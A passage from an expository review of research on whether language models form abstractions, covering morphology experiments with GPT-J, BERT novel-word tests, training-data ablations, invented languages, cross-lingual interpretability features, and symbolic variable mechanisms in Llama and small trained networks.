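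Overall, that version of the exemplar model matched GPT-J best, but not by much. On -ive, its lead over the rule model that counts every occurrence was not statistically significant, and its predictions differed from GPT-J's choices about 30% of the time.

Hofmann and colleagues found further evidence in real words. In all ten classes of adjective they examined, GPT-J preferred the attested noun more strongly when that noun was common in the training text than when it was rare. Frequency shouldn't matter if GPT-J built a noun such as "selfishness" by rule whenever it needed the word, so they conclude that GPT-J handles none of these classes by rule. The result counts against theories in which speakers never store regular forms, but it does not exclude a mixed system, which could store "selfishness" and still apply a general rule to "friquish".

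The comparison with people may matter more for learning efficiency. The exemplar model that counted each word once matched people best, which fits earlier evidence that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern. GPT-J, however, seems to give extra weight to words that occur often. Next-token prediction encourages this because every occurrence of a word adds a term to the loss. The human comparison is small enough that a gap of four percentage points amounts to two words. GPT-J and GPT-4 are several generations old, so newer models may behave differently.

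In an interview with Ravindran (2025), Janet Pierrehumbert, one of the researchers, said that the models probably need so much training data partly because they lack a human-like mental lexicon. This is very close to the argument that a shortage of abstraction explains the gap. Her claim remains a conjecture, because the study compared the choices of trained models and did not measure how much text they would have needed with a different lexicon.

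### Categories made from examples

The two accounts may be less opposed than they seem. In *Abstraction via exemplars?*, Misra and Kim (2023) defend a middle position, in which a network compresses its training examples into its weights and categories arise from that compression. They build on an experiment in which Kim and Smolensky taught BERT new words from single sentences, such as "I saw a wug run" and "that book was very dax!". Training changed only the vectors for the new words. BERT then chose between the words in new contexts, such as "they can find the ___" and "it is quite ___ of you", and did better than chance overall.

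Misra and Kim found that the vector for a new noun moved towards those of known nouns during this training, and that other kinds of word behaved similarly. They then made vectors for new words without this training, using random points from the region that known members of a class occupied in a two-dimensional summary of BERT's vectors. BERT's accuracy at putting these words in the right contexts ranged from 70 per cent (adjectives against verbs) to 93 per cent (adjectives against adverbs), where guessing would give 50 per cent.

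This amounts to a causal test, since placing a word near known nouns was enough to make BERT treat it as a noun. We can't tell from it whether the region is a general category or a cluster of remembered words, and Misra and Kim view it as both. We also can't tell how much text BERT needed to form the region, because BERT had finished its main training before the experiment began.

### Removing a construction from the training text

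In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained small transformers from scratch so that they could control the training data. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which the singular article "a" oddly goes with a plural noun. They found 2,448 sentences with this construction in a collection of about 100 million words, roughly 0.02 per cent of the total, and trained models with and without those sentences.

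To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above four faulty versions, one with the adjective and number swapped ("a five beautiful days") and three with a word missing. The scores were corrected for how common the individual words were. Random guessing would pass 6.25 per cent of items. Models trained on the full collection passed 70 per cent, and models that had seen none of the 2,448 sentences passed 47 per cent. Simple models that counted sequences of two or four words passed none.

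The search for these sentences might have missed a few. To test whether a few missed examples would matter, Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the examples they had found with versions in a scrambled word order, and saw almost no effect on how well the models learned either order. Even models that saw a scrambled version in place of every real example passed only 37 per cent of the equivalent tests on the scrambled order, which was worse than other models did on the real order without having seen it.

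Models trained without the construction seem to have learned it from related phrases. When Misra and Mahowald also removed phrases such as "a few days" or sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural amount as a single unit, the models gave lower scores to "a beautiful five days". Removing a random set of other sentences lowered the scores less. Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look most like the missing construction. In the original text, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do. This pattern is much shallower, but evening out the two frequencies caused one of the largest drops in the scores.

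The experiment shows that the models did not need stored copies of the construction, but not that they used an abstract rule, because an exemplar theorist can say that they relied on its similarity to "a few days". Among models that saw only half of the original examples, those whose examples had more varied adjectives and nouns generally learned the construction better, which fits both accounts.

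### Invented languages

Critics sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021. On a strong reading, the phrase means that everything a model writes depends only on which words and symbols tend to occur together. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested that claim with invented languages. The researchers described each language's rules in ordinary English, gave no examples of correct output, and chose rules that often conflicted with familiar patterns. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama, and Qwen with and without step-by-step reasoning.

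One set of prompts tested whether listing letter pairs that are rare in English is enough to make models use them in a story, as it should be if models merely echo their prompts. When the prompt listed the pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English, the listed pairs made up about 0.2 per cent of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical output. When the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, they made up 57 per cent. OLMo and Qwen with reasoning showed a similar contrast. In another task, some models produced an exactly correct translation into a system that shared no characters with the prompt. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 telling strings from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

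These results are hard to explain by surface patterns alone, but they are weaker evidence of what next-token prediction produces by itself. Llama was the only model in the group without further training to follow instructions, and it gave the weakest results. Its stories in the new language contained hardly any of the rare pairs, and not reliably more than when the prompt only listed them. It did better on some other tasks, though one measure there only required its answers to be closer to the correct ones than random strings were, which is a low standard.

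Evidence from the invented languages also can't settle whether models use general categories or stored examples. A model could not have stored examples of a language that did not exist when it was trained, but its training text probably included ciphers, grammar exercises and other invented languages that it could use as analogies. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction beyond surface patterns exists, and do not identify its form.

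## Meanings shared across languages and wordings

Invented languages show that models can go beyond familiar strings, but real languages show more clearly what models use instead. "Small", "petit" and "小" mean roughly the same thing and have no letters or tokens in common. A model that treats them alike can't be matching strings or relying on similar spelling, as it might when it compares "wug" with "bug". Word order and grammar also change in translation, so few surface cues remain.

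The test has gaps. Training text includes dictionaries, language lessons and translated documents, from which a model could learn that "small" and "petit" go together without having any shared representation of smallness. Names, numbers and borrowed words look the same in many languages. Translations are also rarely exact. The French word "avocat", for example, means both "lawyer" and "avocado".

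Shared meanings could let a multilingual model learn from much less text. If a model has learned from English that small is the opposite of large, and French words lead to the same internal states, it only has to learn which French words go with which states. With separate states for each language, it would have to learn the relation again from French text.

### Opposites in three languages

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a cross-layer transcoder, which works like a sparse autoencoder except that its features predict the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks. They could then trace how features affected one another and the next token.

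Features for smallness and for oppositeness became active in all three languages, and together they activated features for largeness. Separate features represented the prompt's language and turned the answer into "large", "grand" or "大". Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that the researchers called multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams of the circuit.

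The researchers then changed each part of the circuit while the model ran. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym", the model gave a word close in meaning to "small". When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot". In both cases the new features came from an English prompt, but the model still answered in the language of the prompt it was completing. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

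These interventions are much better evidence than shared activity alone. A chain of word pairs, from "hot" to "chaud" to "froid", could also produce the right French answer, but it would not explain why the French prompt had activated the shared features. However, the synonym features took effect only at about four times their natural strength, which may put the model in a state it never normally enters. The method also couldn't show how features change which tokens attention heads attend to, and one important link in this circuit ran through attention.

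A similar experiment varied the wording within English. The researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked Haiku which other symptom to check for. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features that respond to that word became active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's first suggestion changed from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem better than preeclampsia. The patient was a textbook case, and the researchers present the experiment only as an illustration.

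### Whether the features are real

All of this depends on features learned by a second network, and two studies of sparse autoencoders cast doubt on how much such features reveal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features, only 30 per cent of the features matched, so a list of features is not a unique inventory of what the model represents.

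Paulo and Belrose suggest treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations. One autoencoder training run might learn a single feature for temperature, and another might learn separate features for heat and cold. Both could correctly show that the model represents temperature the same way in French and English. A claim about the exact number of features, or about one feature being the model's concept of heat, would be much less certain. Researchers can train several autoencoders and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

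In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied autoencoders to untrained transformers with random weights. An automatic labelling method rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This is probably because even an untrained transformer passes on information about which token it received. A feature that responds only to the word "small" will get a clear label even if the network has learned nothing about the word's meaning. A sensible label is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned an abstraction.

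Multilingual features are less exposed to this objection than most. Random weights give a network no reason to group "small" with "petit" and "小", and "hot" with "chaud" and "热". The best check is still to repeat the whole analysis on an untrained copy of the model, as with the alignment maps discussed earlier. A comparison with unrelated text also helps, because some features respond to almost everything. Anthropic's researchers measured the overlap between a paragraph and its translation as

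overlap = (features active in both) / (features active in either)

and compared it with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features were most language-neutral in the middle layers. Haiku also shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, particularly between English or French and Chinese, which have no alphabet in common.

Another check uses a model's neurons, the individual units inside its feed-forward blocks, instead of learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that on four kinds of subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to account for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. Many researchers had moved away from studying neurons because of superposition.

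They also repeated the antonym task with six words in nine languages, for a total of 54 prompts. One neuron in layer 16 contributed more to the answer in each of the nine prompts about "hot" than in any of the other 45. If the prompts were ranked at random, the nine about "hot" would all come first about once in five billion tries. A neuron in layer 14 separated the prompts about temperature, both hot and cold, from the rest equally well. The shared representation of individual words therefore does not depend on the transcoder.

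The replication was only partial, though. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for the relation "opposite of" and none that controlled the output language by itself. Many neurons may represent the relation together, but they did not show this or test whether changing neurons would change the model's answers in the antonym task.

### How shared meanings form, and the role of English

Activation patching can also test for shared meanings without learned features, and researchers can apply it to copies of a model saved during training. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 26 such copies of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages. In the paper's example, the model is translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers average activations from other runs, in which the model was translating "mill" from Spanish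 into English and from Polish into Russian. They insert this average at the last token of the Estonian word, from a middle layer onwards. If the model then writes "moulin", the French for "mill", the inserted activations must have carried a meaning that the model could express in French, even though they came from runs in four other languages.

For most language pairs, and from early in training, this patching produced the right word at least as often as asking the model to translate it. When the output language was Chinese or Russian, activations averaged over other languages worked at least as well as activations from English alone, so an English stage did not clearly come first. The effect depended on how much of each language the model had seen. English, which made up half of the text for most of training, gained most from the patching, followed by Chinese (3 to 4 per cent of the text)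 and Russian (2 to 3 per cent).

Körner and colleagues read the answers and found that some of the gains were not really better translations. The French word "avocat" means both "avocado" and "attorney". The model translated it as "avocado" without patching and as "attorney" with patching, which happened to be the answer in the data set. Averaging over many languages removes the unintended meaning, since few languages use one word for both. In other cases the model had copied a French word that also exists in English, such as "tour", and patching made it write "tower".

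The finding that these meanings form early has limited bearing on learning efficiency. EuroLLM trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and even one per cent of that is 40 billion. Its developers also deliberately included translated documents in the training text, which gave the model far more direct help in matching languages than ordinary text would. The experiment covered only nouns, translated one at a time.

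Researchers also disagree about the role of English. Some earlier studies found that the middle layers of multilingual models favour English words before the model produces a word in the output language, as if it translated everything into English first. In Haiku, the shared features for largeness were often more strongly connected to English words than to French or Chinese ones. Since most models are trained mainly on English, such results can't show whether sharing meanings across languages requires a dominant language.

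Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training their own models. Four small models in the style of GPT-2 received English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese text, with the share of English ranging from 20 to 90 per cent. For each feature they calculated pₗ, the proportion of its active passages that were in language l, and gave it the score

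H = −(Σ pₗ log pₗ) / log 5

A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, one split equally between two languages scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1. In every mixture, scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and low again near the output. Another model, trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese but no English, had the same pattern, with scores peaking in layers 5 and 6 of 12.

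English is therefore not necessary for a model to develop multilingual features. Harrasse and colleagues also call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture. That claim is harder to accept, because the pattern was missing from their four-layer models, which differed in training text as well as depth. The score also measures only where a feature is active, so a feature for commas would score close to 1 without representing any shared meaning. The researchers partly address this by tracing circuits for individual sentences. They again found multilingual groups of features in the middle layers, but the circuits for words such as "the" stayed mostly specific to one language.

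### Where sharing is only partial

Grammar is a harder case than word meaning because languages differ in which distinctions they mark. Spanish verbs change with almost every subject, English verbs in the present tense mostly add an "s" after "he" or "she", and Chinese verbs don't change. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention heads that handle agreement in 29 languages, using models from five families.

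Their prompts resembled grammar exercises: the name of a verb, the words "in present tense", and a pronoun. They ran the model with one pronoun, such as "I", and replaced the output of a single attention head with its output from a run with another, such as "he". To measure the effect, they took the difference Δ between the model's scores for the two verb endings, counting the ending that goes with "he" as positive:

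recovery = (Δ with the patch − Δ for "I") / (Δ for "he" − Δ for "I")

For example, if Δ were 4 for "he" and −4 for "I", and patching one head raised the value for "I" to −2, that head would recover a quarter of the difference. The researchers did this for every head to get a profile for each language, then correlated the profiles within each model.

Profiles were similar among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject. On a broader measure that could also include languages without such changes, the two groups resembled each other much less. English was closer to the first group when its verb needs an ending, as in "he speaks", than when it doesn't. This is good evidence that the similarity comes from the grammatical operation itself, because the prompts were of the same kind in every language. When a model used the same head for two languages, that head also tended to divide its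 attention between the pronoun, the verb and the rest of the prompt in similar proportions.

The broader measure also varied more among the languages with agreement, so sharing was weaker for predicting the whole verb form than for choosing between two endings. Gidi and colleagues describe the circuits as partially shared. They examined only attention heads and used only artificial prompts that the model got right, so ordinary sentences might show more or less sharing.

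Even when languages share a representation in a model, training on one language can change how the model represents concepts in another. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 models with the same design and 310 million weights each. They trained some only on English and the others on English and one of eight other languages. To compare two models, they first rotated one model's activation space to match the other's as closely as possible on 3,000 common English words. They then measured where each of 1,000 different English concepts fell between 50 pairs of opposites, such as "red" and "white" or "individual" and "collective".

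Two models trained on the same language also disagree somewhat, because they start from different random weights. The researchers therefore subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models from the disagreement between an English-only model and a bilingual one. The difference was positive for all eight languages in each of four comparisons, which controlled in different ways for the amount of English text, the total amount of training, and whether the models were trained on the same English documents. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a scale depending on the second language.

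No comparison could match both the amount of English and the total amount of training, because a bilingual model trains partly on another language. The extra disagreement was smaller when the models had seen equal amounts of English (a median of 0.16 or 0.18) than when they had trained for equally long (0.32 or 0.53), so some of the disagreement in the second case probably arises because the bilingual models had seen less English. A group trained on English and computer code would help to show how much depends on the second language itself.

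The shifts were largest in the middle layers, where other studies find the most sharing. This would be expected if the two languages use the same representations, because text in either language would then change them. The shifts could also come from interference between the languages in a small network with limited space. Mukherjee and colleagues measured where concepts fell, which can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, a shared concept may depend on which languages the model learned.

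### Broad categories and fine distinctions

A model could share meanings across languages and still group them differently from people. Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared models' categories with classic psychological data on how people sort 1,049 items into 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. They treated a good set of categories as a compromise between two costs:

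total cost = I(X; C) + β × distortion

The first term measures how much information the category C gives about the item X. It is 1 bit for eight items in two equal groups and 2 bits for eight items in four equal groups, so using coarser categories makes this term smaller. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its category, and it usually grows as categories become coarser. The constant β sets the relative weight of the two terms.

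Shani and colleagues used a standard clustering method to group each model's word vectors. The groups matched human categories far better than chance, but the vectors captured finer distinctions poorly. For example, people judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, but such judgements correlated only weakly with the similarity between a model's vectors for an item and its category. The models' groups were also more efficient than the human categories by the study's measure. The researchers conclude that models favour compression, whereas people keep detail that makes their categories less efficient but more useful.

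If they are right, it would be odd to say that models need more text because the models compress too little. But the comparison favours the models. It measures distortion in the model's own vector space, and the clustering method chooses groups to keep items close to their centres in that space, so human categories could hardly have done better, however people organise concepts in their minds. The vectors also came from the models' input layer, before context had affected them, while the evidence for shared meanings comes mostly from the middle layers.

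## Variables and rules that apply to any word

A model can use the meaning that "small" and "petit" share, or the way "wug" behaves like other nouns, but some rules apply to words that have nothing in common. Anyone can follow the instruction "say the first word again", whether the first word is "dog", "Thursday" or a made-up word. Such a rule uses a variable, a placeholder like the x in algebra, and works the same way whatever value the variable holds.

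Many cognitive scientists have doubted that neural networks could learn variables. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known argument against it in 1988. As Griffiths and colleagues explain it, anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system guarantees this, because a single rule combines a subject, a verb and an object, whichever words fill those places. The networks of the time did not guarantee it, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that they were poor models of the mind. Some critics replied that specialised networks could be more systematic, and others that people are less systematic than the argument assumed. Newer designs alone didn't settle the matter, since later researchers found that networks trained on perfectly systematic data could still generalise unsystematically.

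In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Gary Marcus argued that people need innate machinery for handling symbols. In a 1999 study, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants two minutes of three-syllable strings that followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga") or ABB ("ga ti ti"). The infants then heard strings of new syllables and paid more attention to those that broke the pattern. Memory for particular syllables can't explain this, because the test syllables were all new.

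### One problem in three stages

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the same two patterns to language models. They built each problem from randomly chosen tokens:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

The first two lines follow ABA, so the answer is "ks". Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, completed 95 per cent of such problems correctly after two examples. Randomly copying one of the two tokens in the last line would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

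An ordinary induction head completes a second "Aunt" with the "Sally" that followed the first. It is little use here because the current token is the last separator, and nearly all the earlier separators came before tokens from the first two lines. None of those tokens is the answer. Yang and colleagues found that Llama uses three other types of attention head.

Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, determine a token's role from its relation to other tokens. At the second "iac", such a head compares the token with earlier ones and finds a match in the first position. According to Yang and colleagues, the head then mainly copies the position of the match within the line, whereas an ordinary head might copy information about the word itself. Its output therefore means roughly "same as the first". The second "ptest" produces much the same output, although "iac" and "ptest" have nothing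 else in common. This shared output is the variable A. If the lines followed ABB, the match would be in the second position and the output would be B.

Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, operate at the last separator, where the model has to produce its answer. They attend to the third token of each complete line, which is A both times, and predict that the variable A comes next, before the model has selected a word for it.

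Retrieval heads, in later layers, use the variable as a pointer to find the token that plays role A in the unfinished line, and they copy that token, "ks". This requires the model to have linked "ks" with A, a step known as binding. Yang and colleagues assume that the model does this by adding a vector for the role to the vector for the word, as earlier research had suggested for other kinds of binding.

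### Separating the variable from the word

To test this account, Yang and colleagues needed to change the variable without changing the word, and the word without changing the variable. They did it by patching activations into the original problem from two others:

| Prompt | First line | Second line | Unfinished line | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
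| Different rule, same answer | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
| Same rule, different answer | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

Suppose a researcher takes an activation from the "different rule" prompt and inserts it into the original. If the activation represents the word the model is about to write, the answer should stay "ks", because that is the answer to both prompts. If it represents the variable, it changes A to B, and the model should answer "ixe", the value of B in the original prompt. Since "ixe" is the wrong answer to either prompt, it is unlikely to appear for an unrelated reason.

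The variable in the "same rule" prompt is also A, so patching the variable should make no difference, but patching the word should change the answer to "ixe".

The researchers measured each effect with the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. If z(ixe) and z(ks) are the scores before patching, and z* marks the scores afterwards, the effect is

s = [z*(ixe) − z*(ks)] − [z(ixe) − z(ks)]

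With invented numbers, if "ixe" scored 4 points below "ks" before patching and 1 point above it afterwards, s would be 5.

Changing the variable had an effect in early layers at the third token of each complete line, and in middle layers at the last separator. Changing the word had an effect in later layers, also at the last separator. The three-stage account predicts this order. The heads also mattered for the model's normal performance. When the researchers switched off the highest-scoring heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to switch off almost every head in the model to do as much damage.

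The researchers also tested twelve other models for the mechanism. Given ten complete lines, all the models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families solved nearly every problem and had all three types of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads. Model size probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the largest GPT-2 model has 1.5 billion weights and the smallest successful model, from the Gemma family, has only slightly more. The GPT-2 models were also trained on much less text.

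### How abstract the variables are

Llama's variables are not perfectly abstract, because the outputs of its symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads also contain some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a decoder to distinguish ABA from ABB with one set of tokens and tested it with entirely different ones. The decoder was right more than 98 per cent of the time, so part of each output represents the rule in a form that doesn't depend on the words.

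It is less clear whether that form depends on how the problem is laid out. Llama's symbolic induction heads are largely the same as those that produce function vectors, which Eric Todd and colleagues described in 2024. A function vector combines the outputs of a few attention heads and represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving opposites. To find these heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples to obscure the task. They then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. Across all of Llama's heads, this measure correlated strongly with the scores for symbolic induction (r = 0.86), while the correlation between symbolic and ordinary induction was 0.11.

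According to *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), function vectors depend heavily on the format of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 70B they clustered by format rather than by concept, and their average similarity within a format was 0.90, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A different set of heads produced "concept vectors", which clustered by concept across formats. So a head can help cause the right answer without representing the task in a way that carries over to other formats. Yang and colleagues wrote all their ABA and ABB problems in the same layout, so their experiments didn't test whether Llama's variables carry over to other formats.

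The researchers also tried two other tasks. In one, the model had to continue a pattern such as "i j k" becoming "i j l". In the other, it completed verbal analogies, and the researchers again kept the answer constant while changing the relation. For example, "idle" completes both "rich : poor, fearful : brave, energetic :" (opposites) and "impoverished : poor, courageous : brave, lazy :" (synonyms). Llama went through the same three stages on both tasks, but not always with the same heads. The scores for letter patterns correlated moderately to strongly with those for ABA and ABB problems, but the correlations involving verbal analogies were lower or negative. Llama therefore seems to have several partly specialised mechanisms for variables rather than a single general one.

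Yang and colleagues think their results undermine the claim that networks need innate symbols, but support the older claim that abstract reasoning needs symbols of some kind. A defender of innate symbols could reply that transformers start with some useful built-in structure. Attention heads compare tokens from the start of training, and separate weights determine which tokens they attend to and what they copy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both points and leave open how much these features contribute.

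### Networks trained only on the rules

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on only ABA and ABB problems. Each problem had five tokens, which made up one complete example and one unfinished one. The standard network had the same design as GPT-2 small, which had done badly on Yang and colleagues' problems after training on web pages. That design could learn the rules when trained on suitable data.

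Li and Webb measured abstraction by trying to switch the rule inside the network. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector e_A. They did the same for 1,000 ABB prompts containing the same tokens to get e_B. Then, on a new ABA prompt, they changed the activation z at the third token to

z′ = z − e_A + e_B

in every layer at once. On ABB prompts they exchanged the two vectors. The flip rate is the percentage of prompts on which the network then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. After "dog cat dog cow hen", for example, the normal answer is "cow" and a flip changes it to "hen".

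A high flip rate means that adding the same vector switches the rule whatever the words are, as we would expect if the network represents the rule separately from the words. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the network may have learned no rule, or may represent it in too complicated a way for adding a vector to switch it.

Li and Webb varied the diversity of the training data in four ways:

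| What varied | Less diverse | Flip rate | More diverse | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different training problems | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Share of tokens that had only one role | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |

Some of these comparisons are more informative than others. The networks with very few training problems memorised them and failed on new ones, so their low flip rates are unsurprising. The comparison between two rules and ten also changed the length of the patterns, from three tokens to five (ABCBA, for example).

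The vocabulary comparison is better controlled, since every network had 2 million different training problems. With 50 tokens, there are only 4,900 possible complete examples (50 × 49 pairs of tokens, under two rules), so each would appear about 400 times in the training data. With 500 tokens, there are 499,000, and each would appear about four times. A network with the smaller vocabulary could therefore memorize which rule each example follows. Li and Webb say only that these networks relied on simple token statistics, so this explanation is possible but not established.

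### A shortcut and a late switch

The shortcut is clearest with tokens that had only one role. In the most extreme training data, half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. Suppose "dog" and "cow" are A-words, while "cat" and "hen" are B-words. After "dog cat dog cow hen", a network can identify "dog" in third place as an A-word and copy the fourth token, "cow", without detecting that "dog" occurred twice.

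This shortcut always works until the roles change. Li and Webb's reversed test would include problems such as "cat dog cat hen cow". The third token is now a B-word, so a network using the shortcut copies the fifth token, "cow", instead of the correct answer, "hen". With a vocabulary of 100, networks trained on the most extreme data scored near the maximum on ordinary problems and failed the reversed ones. With larger vocabularies, networks passed both tests even when every token had only one role in training. Perhaps one rule was easier to learn than thousands of separate word roles.

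Even networks with small vocabularies eventually changed their approach. The low flip rates for vocabularies of 50 and 100 were measured when the networks first reached 95 per cent accuracy. When Li and Webb continued training well past that point, the flip rates rose sharply. For the standard network with 50 tokens, this took about 6.5 times as long as reaching 95 per cent accuracy. The delay resembles grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to do well on new cases after much more training. Here, however, the networks were already doing well on new problems, so a test of their answers alone would have missed the change.

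The delay also depended on the size of the network. A much smaller transformer, with two layers and about half a million weights, learned the task more slowly than the larger network, but it had already learned the abstraction by the time it could do the task. Its flip rate was 96 per cent when it first reached the accuracy threshold. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to learn the statistical solution.

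Abstractions can form late in next-token predictors, but with 500 or more tokens, accuracy and flip rates rose together. The delay came from repetitive data and a network large enough to exploit the repetition.

### Whether the design matters

Li and Webb then removed the features of transformers that might help with symbols. One version had separate feed-forward weights for each position in the prompt. Another used the same weights to determine which positions to attend to and what to copy from them. A third replaced the direct comparison of vectors with a small learned network. With a vocabulary of 10,000, the first two had flip rates of 100 per cent and the third averaged about 90 per cent.

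They also trained a multilayer perceptron, a network with no attention heads, which received the whole prompt as one long vector. Its flip rate was 100 per cent in all five runs. It took about 40,000 training steps to reach its highest accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. It was as vulnerable to the shortcut as the transformer when its vocabulary was small.

The result for the perceptron is strong evidence that attention isn't necessary, but the test was looser than the one for transformers. A perceptron has no separate activations for the third token, so Li and Webb had to add the vector to its entire internal state. A successful flip shows that the perceptron represents the rule independently of the words, but not how it works out or applies the rule, which Li and Webb say is still unknown.

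A second task gave similar results. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the network has to bind each person to the right attribute to answer "tall". Li and Webb measured whether changing a vector would make the network answer with the other person's attribute. This worked every time when tokens could play either role, but only 44 per cent of the time when each token appeared only as a person or only as an attribute. Both the transformer and the perceptron reached 100 per cent with diverse data.

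The small networks did not necessarily work in the same way as Llama. The standard transformer developed symbol abstraction heads, all in its first layer, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, it stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in different parts of the activation at the last position, and only one of those parts determined the output. The second token was already in that part when the rule was ABB, but when the rule was ABA, the middle layers rotated the activation so that the first token took its place. Li and Webb confirmed this with probes trained on one rule and tested on the other. In the first five layers, the probes identified the role of a token, and from the eighth layer onwards they identified the correct answer.

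Each prompt contained only one complete example, so the network didn't have to combine evidence from several lines. This may be why it didn't develop symbolic induction heads. Li and Webb suspect that these heads develop only when the rules are more varied and it is less certain which one applies, but they haven't tested this. Their experiments therefore explain how one part of Llama's mechanism could arise from data, but not the whole mechanism.

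### Words that never appeared in training

A rule that applies to any word should also apply to a new one. Li and Webb gave their networks an easier test, which used new combinations of tokens from the training vocabulary.

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that, under some conditions, multilayer perceptrons trained by standard methods can't reach arbitrarily low error on tasks of this kind when the symbols are new, however long they train. Suitable weights exist, but training doesn't find them because it gives the network no way to tell one unseen symbol from another. The paper also proves a positive result for transformers.

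Yet *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) describes a perceptron that succeeded with new symbols. The researchers trained the network on half of a set of symbols to judge whether two were the same or different, then tested it on the other half. Its performance improved as the set grew, and became nearly perfect beyond about 4,096 symbols. The proof and the experiment may present symbols to the network differently, which would matter because a network can only recognise a new symbol if its input has something in common with those of familiar symbols. Language models rarely face entirely new symbols, because they represent unfamiliar words as sequences of familiar tokens.

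### What diversity costs

Other experiments link diverse data with general solutions. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) covers tasks that include fitting straight-line relationships to data. As the number of different training tasks increased, transformers consistently shifted from memorising those tasks to handling new ones. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a similar division between memorising and generalising in transformers trained on sequences generated by 8 to 1,024 random processes. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, however, concludes that the ability to draw analogies is also highly sensitive to model size and training method.

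These results are good evidence against the strongest form of the symbols argument. Networks can learn variables without built-in symbols, and Llama learned something close to variables from next-token prediction on ordinary text. The results are weaker evidence about reasoning in general, because ABA and ABB are about the simplest rules that need a variable, and Li and Webb's networks had nothing else to learn. Ordinary text mixes many rules with exceptions and facts, and nobody has yet shown which of its properties led Llama to develop symbol abstraction heads.

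The results are mixed for learning efficiency. The networks needed large amounts of varied data to acquire abstraction. Li and Webb's transformer processed 24 problems at each step, so it saw roughly 480,000 before it mastered two rules. Marcus's infants noticed a change of pattern after two minutes of listening. The comparison is unfair in some ways, since the infants had seven months of experience and only had to notice the change, while the networks began with random weights and had to produce the right answer. But it does suggest that a system can acquire variables and still need a lot of data to do so.

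But in the vocabulary experiment, raising the vocabulary from 100 tokens to 500 raised the flip rate from 5 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, even though the number of different training problems stayed at 2 million. If the same holds for ordinary text, a model could develop variables sooner from a more varied collection than from a repetitive one of the same size.

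## Models of the process that produced the data

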